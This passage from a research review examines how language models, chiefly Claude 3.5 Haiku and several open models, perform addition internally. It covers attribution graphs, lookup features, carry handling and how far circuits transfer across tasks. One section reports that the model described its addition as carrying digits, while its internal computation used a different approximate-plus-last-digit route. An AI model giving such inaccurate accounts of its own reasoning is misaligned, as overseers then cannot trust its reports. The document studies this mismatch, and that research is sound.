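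Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show where their contribution comes from. For one sample prompt in the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the tokens of the prompt, and the rest started in error terms.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the heads attend to "36" and "59". It shows only what they move from those positions to the last token. This matters less for addition than for many other tasks, because the hard part of a sum is combining the numbers rather than finding them. But on a multiple-choice question, Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph did not show how the model had picked the right option.

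The full graphs are too large to read, so an algorithm removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

### Reading features from maps of 10,000 sums

Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" because the "calc:" prefix helps the 18-layer model. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't need the prefix and answers all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly.

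To label a feature, they borrowed the square maps of Nikankin and colleagues and plotted its activation at "=" for all 10,000 pairs of operands. For sums in this format, the map describes the feature's behaviour completely. They found three main kinds of feature:

| Kind | Responds to | Pattern on the map | Examples on "36+59=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | one operand | horizontal or vertical stripes | a number that ends in 9; a number near 57 |
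| Lookup | a combination of both operands | a grid of points, or a patch | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9; a number near 36 plus a number near 60 |
| Sum | the result | diagonal stripes | the sum ends in 5; the sum is near 92 |

The maps corrected several mistakes. Working only from examples of ordinary text, the researchers had mislabeled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because the numbers that followed it ended in 5. The map distinguishes the two because a sum feature would also fire for 7 and 8. Researchers can't make such maps for most subjects, so labels for features outside arithmetic are less reliable.

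### Two routes to 95

In Lindsey and colleagues' simplified graph, the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel:

1. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5".
2. On the approximate path, features for the rough size of each number activate the lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates "the sum is near 92".
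3. The two paths meet in features for sums that end in 95, which together with the other sum features produce the answer.

The graph in "Circuit Tracing" also has a path of intermediate precision between these two.

The approximate path has to use more than the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus one in the fifties gives a sum from 80 to 98, and both 85 and 95 end in 5. But if the path represents each operand to within 2, the sum lies between 91 and 99, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model can therefore get the right tens digit without a separate carry step.

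Ameisen and colleagues explain the lookup features with a short argument. A feature applies its threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose these inputs come separately from the two operands, and write $f(a,b)$ for the value before the threshold, measured relative to it. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature for "the sum is 5" adds one contribution from each operand and fires when the total is positive, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must both be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would fire for a sum that isn't 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the separate operands and a general sum feature, which the lookup features provide.

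The argument doesn't show that the intermediate step has to be a table of digit pairs. The transcoder's training favours features that are rarely active, so it might divide a smooth code for the last digit into ten features, one for each digit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and suspect that some of the less important ones are by-products of periodic number codes. They see the two paths as rough and precise versions of the periodic method that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, although a few features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, have no periodic description.

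### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They replaced each feature's activation with its negative and measured the effect on later features and on the answer:

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| Operand ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the approximate path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
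| Operand ends in 9 | The last-digit path weakens, the approximate path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either operand | The approximate path weakens, and the last-digit path stays intact |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers |
| Sum ends in 95 | The predictions spread over a wider range |

These results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate. Both wrong answers are in the nineties, so the model still had a rough estimate of the sum. The range of five after the lookup feature was suppressed is also consistent with this, because any range shorter than ten contains at most one number with the right last digit.

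The evidence for how the digits combine is weaker. Ameisen and colleagues note that 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, which ends in the same digit as 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into these numbers.

Some of the agreement between the intervention results and the graph is also automatic. The interventions kept the attention patterns fixed, so a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the path and on the final answer. The researchers chose the layers for each intervention to give the largest effect. They also set features to negative values, which never occur in normal use, so the interventions may have pushed the model into unusual states. Ameisen and colleagues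 use negative values because setting features to zero often has too little effect, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Even so, the experiment tests whether one heuristic depends on another, which Nikankin and colleagues' knockouts did not test. Suppressing a feature for a single digit of an operand weakened the lookup feature, the feature for the last digit of the sum and the feature for 95. Ameisen and colleagues therefore speak of a "Graph of Heuristics" rather than a bag of heuristics.

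### From one sum to the others

A graph describes only one prompt. To find out whether "36+59=" is typical, Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed connections between features, which they call *virtual weights*. The virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ measures how well the directions that $s$ writes match the direction that $t$ reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\ W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

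The sum covers the layers between the two features. Many large virtual weights are meaningless because they connect features that are never active on the same text, so the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems.

Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last few layers. The graph for "36+59=" therefore seems to be an instance of a general pattern. But virtual weights describe the transcoder, and interventions are needed to show that the model works the same way. For plain sums, the paper reports interventions only on 36 + 59.

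### The lookup feature in a list of references

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active. They often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5, even where nothing looked like a sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, an observation begins at minute 6. The earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
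- In a table of costs that rise by $8,970 per month, the last value is $26,880, so the next one begins with 35.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995.

The researchers tested the citation example by intervening on the lookup feature. Suppressing it changed the predicted year, mostly through its effect on later features. Replacing it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum. This is stronger evidence for the lookup step than the answers 98 and 91, because only one result was expected from the swap, and it occurred. It is also harder to explain as a quirk of the "calc:" format. But the test covers a single citation, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report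 how often the feature is active where no addition is involved. They also don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

Lookup features can supply an intermediate result as well as a final answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the graph for this prompt contains lookup features for 4 + 5. These push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the second effect outweigh the first. Lindsey and colleagues call this graph "suggestive" of a general strategy for reusing the same calculation in different problems.

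### How the model says it added

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Their graph for the answer "95" in this conversation contained the same add, lookup and sum features as before.

The explanation is right that the model combines 6 and 9. But the graph has no step in which the model carries a 1 or adds the tens digits, and the explanation leaves out the approximate path. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped its method of adding without requiring it to describe that method.

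The mismatch is convincing for the approximate path, because the interventions on the shorter prompt support that path. It is less certain that the model doesn't carry at all. The published graph is simplified, and a carry could be hidden in an error term or in a feature that the researchers left out. A direct test would be to suppress the last-digit path, so that the model answers 98, and see whether its explanation changes. If the explanation still described 6 + 9 = 15, it would clearly not depend on the calculation.

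### Looking for the same graph in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the published cases were selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples "existence proofs". The addition study can therefore show that one capable model uses two paths on one sum, and make it likely that the model uses them for other two-digit sums, but it can't show that language models in general add this way.

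Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise features in their 18-layer model, which gets 98.6% of the sums right. This is a second model, but the same team studied it with the same method.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, partially replicated these findings in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced influence between the model's own neurons, so they needed neither a transcoder nor error terms, though they too kept the attention patterns fixed. For each of the 10,000 sums, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the answer. They then looked for neurons whose contribution distinguished sums ending in a particular digit from all others. They scored each neuron by the probability that it contributes more to a random sum ending in that digit than to a random sum that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance,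 and scores near 0 or 1 both mean that the neuron is informative.

For each of the ten last digits, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron with a score of 0.9 or higher, or 0.1 or lower. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995. As a control, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. Only 2 and 5, which both divide 10, produced clear examples, while scores for 3, 7 and 9 stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Neurons for the tens digit were common but less clear-cut. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may instead track the approximate size of the sum, which would match the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

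The replication covers the end of each path but not the middle. Arora and colleagues list neurons for the last digit, the tens digit and remainders of the sum, but none for pairs of input digits such as 6 and 9. Their search used only properties of the result, so it wasn't designed to find lookup neurons. Their evidence also comes from estimated contributions, not from interventions on the sums. Feucht and colleagues found periodic neurons in the base version of the same model, which suggests that the middle step in that model may not work like a table of digit pairs.

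Public tools now make it possible to search for the whole graph. In *open source circuit tracing*, Anthropic announced software that produces attribution graphs for open models and lets users change the features. Its examples cover multi-step reasoning and multilingual text in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen-3 models, reports that each graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two to compute. The fixed attention patterns may also become less of a limitation, since Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an extension by a Fudan University team that adds attention to the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

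A replication in Gemma or Qwen would probably produce graphs that differ from Haiku's, because both models tokenize 95 digit by digit. Llama-3.2-1b tokenizes 95 as a single token, so it would allow a closer comparison.

A matching graph would not show how much of its form comes from the transcoder. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to a task that other researchers had analysed in GPT-2, in which the model has to produce a number greater than a given one. The method recovered interesting structure, but Goodfire also saw hints that transcoders may divide up a mechanism differently from the model. For addition, one could check this by swapping the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with other lookup features across many sums and comparing the results with those of swapping the model's own periodic directions.

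## Digit-level experiments: separate digits and carries

The published graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 contains no step that carries a 1. Written addition needs one, because 3 + 5 is only 8 and the 9 in 95 depends on the carry from 6 + 9. With 52 in place of 59, the same tens digits would give 88. If $t_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$ (the units are column 0) and $c_i$ is the carry into that column, the answer's digit and the next carry are

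$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

with $c_0 = 0$. A model that treated the two columns of 36 + 59 as unrelated problems would answer 85.

### Swapping the neurons for one digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all encode a three-digit number as a single token, so tokenization doesn't force them to treat digits separately.

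They recorded activations at the last token on 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, none of which involved a carry. To find neurons for the units, they grouped the prompts by their pair of units digits, so that 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the group "7 and 1". They then gave each neuron a *Fisher score*:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts with digit pair $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and $\mu$ is its overall mean. The score is high if the activation depends mostly on that digit pair. All neurons that score above a threshold form the units circuit, and the same procedure gives the tens and hundreds circuits.

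The thresholds are fairly low. A score of 0.5 means that the digit pair explains only a third of the variation in a neuron's activation, so the rest may come from the other digits. The circuits are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%.

Baeumel and colleagues tested these circuits by intervention. They ran the model on one sum, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and replaced the activations of one circuit with those from another sum, such as 261 + 512 = 773. Swapping the units circuit should give 573. The main experiment used 200 pairs of carry-free additions that share one number and differ in every digit of the other. The table gives the results for pairs that share the first number. Its last four columns show the average change in probability, in percentage points, and the final column is the remainder after the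 other three.

| Model | Circuit swapped | Answer changed as intended | Original answer | Intended answer | Other mixtures of the two answers' digits | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | units | 51% | −78.9 | +30.9 | +18.2 | +29.8 |
| | tens | 33% | −57.3 | +22.8 | +8.4 | +26.1 |
| | hundreds | 68.5% | −77.0 | +45.6 | +6.7 | +24.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | units | 24% | −36.9 | +23.2 | +6.4 | +7.3 |
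| | tens | 15% | −28.7 | +17.7 | +3.4 | +7.6 |
| | hundreds | 33.5% | −41.4 | +29.7 | +2.4 | +9.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | units | 44% | −86.2 | +27.8 | +23.7 | +34.7 |
| | tens | 54% | −83.2 | +42.6 | +11.2 | +29.5 |
| | hundreds | 51.5% | −77.8 | +37.4 | +6.3 | +34.1 |

In every row, the intended answer gains more probability than all the other mixtures combined. This is good evidence that the three groups of neurons have different roles, because swapping arbitrary neurons would not be expected to favour one digit. But the separation is far from complete. Swapping the units circuit also raised the probability of changing the units and tens together by 10.6 points in Llama 3 8B, and of changing only the hundreds by 11.3 points in OLMo 2 7B. In both models, roughly a third or more of the probability lost by the original answer went to answers that no mixture of the two sums' digits can produce. Baeumel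 and colleagues also report each circuit at the threshold that worked best, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

### Where the carry goes

None of the sums so far involves a carry, as 36 + 59 does. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues took the units activations from a sum with a carry, such as 347 + 415 = 762, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units circuit passed on the carry, the answer should become 582, but the probability of 572, the answer without the carry, rose much more. Similarly, swapping the tens circuit changed the tens digit but mostly left the hundreds digit alone. The two-digit equivalent would be to insert the units activations from "36+59=" into "36+52=" and get 85 instead of 95.

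Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism probably handles carries, but the tens circuit could also compute the carry itself. The last token already has both numbers in full, so neurons for the tens could respond to the units digits there. After the swap, they would still receive 6 and 2 as the units digits and would leave the tens digit at 8. Inserting the tens activations from "36+59=" into "36+52=" would test this. The two prompts have the same tens digits, but only the first has a carry, so an answer of 98 would mean that the tens circuit includes the carry.

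### Reading the carry with probes

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes at the last token to look for carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For three-digit sums, one probe per column predicted whether that column produced a carry. Accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three columns by layer 19.

Yan describes four stages based on these and other probes. By about layer 14, probes can identify the type of expression in the prompt, for example whether the two numbers are equal. The carries and the sum become readable by layer 19, but the separate digits of the sum are reliably readable only after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the right answer first becomes the top token somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

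None of this evidence comes from an intervention. A linear probe can read a carry that the model hasn't computed, just as it can with a sum. The tens column produces a carry exactly when the two-digit numbers at the end of the operands add up to 100 or more, so the probe only has to compare a weighted sum of the operands' digits with a threshold. The timing fits this explanation. In the base version of the model, the operands reach the last token in layers 15 and 16, shortly before the probes become accurate.

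The order of the middle stages is also uncertain. Yan probed for the sum within narrow ranges such as 500 to 509, where all the sums share their first two digits and the probe only had to identify the last one. The separate digit probes had to work across sums from many ranges. They may have become accurate later because their task was harder, not because the model finds the whole sum first and then splits it into digits.

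### Sums that need more than the next column

A model that writes its answer one digit at a time must choose the first digit before writing the others. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. The carry from 7 + 5 turns the 9 into a 10, which in turn carries and makes the 3 a 4. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models take only the next column into account.

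Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B give each digit its own token. Just before these models wrote the hundreds digit, linear probes could read that digit well and the tens digit less well, but they identified the units digit at most 24% of the time. In Llama-3-8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes could read all three.

Baeumel and colleagues turned this into an explicit rule. If the next column adds up to $t$ and the largest carry that could enter it is $c_{\max}$, the model picks at random between two values for the carry out of it:

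$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1, so the two values differ only if $t = 9$. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry is 1 in either case. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the rule amounts to choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

To test the rule, they compared five kinds of carry, with 100 sums of each. The table gives the accuracy of the hundreds digit.

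| Sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |

The errors occur almost only where the rule predicts them. This evidence is behavioural and involves no intervention, but it is more informative than the probes because it concerns the models' answers.

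It also shows that the rule is too strict. In the last two rows, both models do much better than the 50% a coin toss would give, so they must have some information about the units. Their overall accuracy is also mostly higher than the rule predicts. The rule should get only about 95% of first digits right, because 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4%, close to what they measured, because they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Gemma-7B reached 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral-7B reached 94.6% and 97.5%.

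Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and about 30% of the time the digits in the next column don't determine it. The accuracy of the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, though with eight or more numbers it fell further than predicted. But carries can't explain all the errors. No carry enters the units column, yet when given no example, Gemma-7B got the units digit of four-number sums right only 58% of the time and Mistral-7B 64%.

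### The carry as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest an explanation for this partial knowledge. They propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the digit in question, let $r_j$ be the sum of the digits $j$ columns to its right. The *carry potential* is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

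and the carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, $\Phi = 15/10 = 1.5$, so the carry is 1. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and for 147 + 252 it is 0.99. A small error in the estimate wouldn't matter in the first case but could easily change the answer in the other two.

If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a wrong carry is

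$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The errors clustered near whole values of $\Phi$, and the formula fitted them with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and $\sigma \approx 0.05$. At that level, the model picks the wrong carry about 16% of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.05 from a whole number, but almost never when it is 0.15 away. With four numbers $\sigma$ rose to 0.12, and with five to 0.25.

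An estimate of this kind would look like a rule that uses little beyond the next column, because each further column counts for a tenth as much as the one before it. It also fits Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B better than a coin toss does. For two-number sums whose tens digits add to 9, the formula with $\sigma = 0.05$ gives an average accuracy of about 72% on the hundreds digit. Over the two hard rows of the table, Mistral-7B averages 74% and Gemma-7B about 84%. The comparison is rough because the value of $\sigma$ comes from a different model and much longer sums.

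The internal evidence for the account comes mostly from probes and two-dimensional maps of the final layer, and it is harder to interpret than the error pattern. On these maps, activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and within each cluster they group by carry. Activations with the same column sum form a path between clusters. For a column sum of 3, the path runs from digit 3 with no carry to digit 4 with a carry of 1, then to digit 5 with a carry of 2.

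Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer activations along such a path. Cases close to a threshold needed a smaller push to switch between 4 and 5 than cases far from it. This is weak evidence about how the model adds. The direction of the push is the difference between the average activation for writing 4 and the average for writing 5, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the final layer. A push in that direction should change the digit however the model arrived at it, and nearly tied choices should change first.

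A separate test suggests that the carry is the weak part. Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the column sum and another to read $\Phi$, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter version that allowed no margin of error in $\Phi$, the share rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum. The column sums are therefore easy to recover even where the model answers wrongly. But the correction only replaces the output, so it doesn't test how the model uses either quantity. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge they have not located a full circuit.

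### Exact carrying in small transformers

Small transformers trained only on addition can learn an exact procedure. Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. The model handles each digit in a separate stream, with attention heads that add a pair of digits or detect a carry. But it fails when a carry has to pass through several columns, as in 445 + 555.

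Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, removed this weakness by using two or three layers and adding many long carries to the training data. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. The accurate models give each column one of three labels:

| Digits add up to | Label |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | no carry |
| 9 | uncertain |
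| 10 or more | carry |

An uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. The units column can't receive a carry, so it is never uncertain, and every label eventually becomes definite. On 147 + 255, the tens column (4 + 5) starts uncertain, takes the label "carry" from the units column (7 + 5), and raises the hundreds digit from 3 to 4. On 36 + 59, the units column (6 + 9) has the label "carry" from the start.

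In four of the models, Quirke and colleagues intervened by swapping activations between problems that differed only in the carry that decides a digit. The swap changed exactly the affected digit, and control swaps did not. In a five-digit model, they also mean-ablated all but 48 of its 152 components, and the model kept 94% of its accuracy. When they left 48 random components intact instead, it kept none.

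None of these studies found a comparable result in a pretrained model. The probes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct show only that carries are readable, the swaps in Llama 3 8B rule out some locations for the carry, and Mistral, Gemma and Qwen make the kind of errors an inexact method would produce. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models. A comparison by Wen and colleagues suggests why pretrained models differ from small addition models. A partly trained small addition model made errors near whole values of $\Phi$, as Qwen3-4B does, while a fully trained one had more clearly separated internal clusters. Exact carrying may therefore require far more training on long carries than ordinary text provides.

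### Answers written one digit at a time

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to avoid the carry by combining a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit. A model that has to write the tens digit first can use this method only if it works out the last digit in advance. For example, an estimate of 88 to 92 for 36 + 54 doesn't determine whether the tens digit is 8 or 9.

Such a model also has less to compute at each step. To write the 9 of 95, it needs only the tens digits and whether the units carry, and it can leave the 5 for the next step. Gemma 2 9B appears to divide the work in this way. Baeumel and colleagues found that when it was about to write the hundreds digit, 70–90% of the neurons in its late layers depended on the hundreds digits. Neurons that depended on the tens digits were common only in layers 28 to 31, just after the operands arrive, and may determine the carry. Replacing the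 hundreds circuit's activations with those from another sum raised the probability of that sum's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points, but swapping so many neurons is close to replacing the whole MLP.

Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token and a six-digit answer as two, so carries within a token can be compared with carries between tokens in the same model. On three-digit sums where a carry had to pass from the units through the tens, it got all 100 hundreds digits right, since the whole answer is one token. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry starts in the tens and has to pass through the hundreds to reach the thousands, which are in the other token. The accuracy of the thousands digit dropped sharply on these sums, but stayed high when the carry started in the adjacent hundreds column.

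## Transfer tests: other operations, words and code

Almost every experiment so far used addition problems written in digits. A circuit found on "36+59=" could be the model's general arithmetic circuit, or the model could use different components for "154−59=" or "thirty-six plus fifty-nine". Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B reuses its addition neurons for months and hours, but those questions still require addition. Other studies changed the operation, the wording, the language or the length of the numbers to see which parts of the circuit still matter.

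### Other operations

In Llama 3-8B, two operators share, on average, about 70% of their 3,200 important neurons, so on average no more than about 30% of an operator's important neurons can be unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% are unique, which overstates how much the operators differ. The 45% appears to come from the *intersection over union* (IoU, or Jaccard similarity), the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average IoU was 0.54, so the other 46% of the combined set belongs to only one of the two operators.

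Two random sets of this size would share only 1.4%, so the overlap is substantial. But it doesn't show that the model adds and subtracts in the same way. A neuron that promotes numbers in the nineties helps with 36 + 59, 154 − 59 and 19 × 5, even if the model uses a different method for each.

The attention heads overlap too. Addition and subtraction share four of their six heads. Multiplication's 20 heads include all six from subtraction, five from division and four from addition, so the four circuits together contain only 22 heads. Multiplication seems to rely largely on the same heads as the other operations, plus many more whose role is unclear.

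The accounts of addition don't extend equally well to other operations. A model with a Clock could subtract by subtracting angles, and in GPT-J the helix restored 95% of the real vector's effect on $a - 23$. Multiplying two numbers doesn't correspond to any simple combination of their angles, and for $a \times 1.5$ the helix restored only 66%. The bag of heuristics covers all four operations because a list of rules can describe almost any function, which also makes the account harder to refute.

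Evidence on division is especially limited because the answers vary so little. Naganna and colleagues chose prompts to get as many different answers as possible, but found only about 96 different answers for division written in symbols. They advise caution with these results.

### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

IoU counts the components that two circuits share but ignores how much each one contributes. *Cross-task faithfulness* instead measures how well the circuit for one task supports another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used both measures. To apply the circuit from task $B$ to task $A$, they run the model on a prompt $x$ from task $A$ and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$, also from task $A$. The score is the average over prompts of

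$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_B(x) - m(\tilde{x})}{m(x) - m(\tilde{x})}$$

For most tasks, $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer, and $m_B$ is its value when only the circuit from task $B$ is intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the model's $m$, and 0 means that $m_B$ is no better than the value of $m$ on the corrupted prompt.

A small invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose that patching everything on "36+59=" would lower $m$ by 10 logits, and that each component's contribution simply adds to the others. Component p contributes 6 logits, q, r and s contribute 1 each, t and u contribute 0.5 each, and v and w contribute nothing. Three experiments find the following circuits:

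| Task used to find the circuit | Components | IoU with the addition circuit | Faithfulness on "36+59=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in digits | p, q, r, s | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Addition in words | p, t, u, v | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Subtraction in digits | q, r, s, w | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The circuit for words shares only one component with the circuit for digits but preserves most of the digit circuit's effect, because that component contributes most of that effect. The subtraction circuit shares three components with the digit circuit but lacks that one. In a real network, contributions don't simply add up. If p were the only head that copies 59 to the last token, the subtraction circuit might preserve none of the effect.

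A high score on either measure doesn't show that the components do the same thing in both tasks. Cross-task faithfulness reuses only the list of components to keep, while all the activations come from the task being tested.

### Arithmetic and language

Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models. They used gradients to score the connections between components rather than the components themselves, and kept the top 2.5%. The table shows how well circuits from different tasks support calculations such as "2 * 1 + 3".

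| Task used to find the circuit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same calculations in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| The same calculations in words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Spelling out an expression without calculating it | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category ("roses, and other" flowers) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

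In the two larger models, the circuit for calculations in words does nearly as well as the one for digits, or slightly better, even though its answers are number words. The two measures do conflict for the spelling circuit, which has low overlap with the calculation circuit but restores 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

The fixed circuit size is probably part of the reason. Spelling out an expression is easy, so a circuit with 2.5% of the connections may include many that the task doesn't need. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuit helped less with calculation in Qwen3-8B. Cross-task faithfulness therefore depends on how large a circuit the experimenter allows.

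Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate, but the evidence is stronger in one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation circuit scores only 0.05 on naming categories, while the category circuit scores 0.34 on calculation, more than half of the calculation circuit's own score. Testing a random set of connections of the same size would show how much of that 0.34 any circuit could restore.

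They also tested whether models use the same circuit to parse sentences and arithmetic expressions, since both have nested parts. In one task, the model has to give the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5", and in the other, the head word of a sentence's lowest constituent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expression circuit scored 0.26 on sentences, compared with 0.75 for the sentence circuit. On expressions, the sentence circuit scored 0.12, compared with 0.51 for the expression circuit. The model therefore doesn't seem to have one parser for both.

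Ablation gives clearer evidence of the separation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They identified the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons with those from an altered prompt lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

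The formal reasoning domain combines nine arithmetic tasks with logic and computer code. Some arithmetic neurons may therefore be used for formal reasoning in general, although the domain-wide averages don't show how heavily logic depends on them.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Mamidanna and colleagues' pared-down circuit for Llama-3-8B failed almost completely on word problems and Python code. Naganna and colleagues tested whether the model still uses the same later MLP neurons across formats. They gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and code, all with single-token numbers as answers. In all three formats, a probe could first decode the answer more than half the time at layer 19 in the 8B model, layer 18 in the 3B model and layer 14 in the 1B model.

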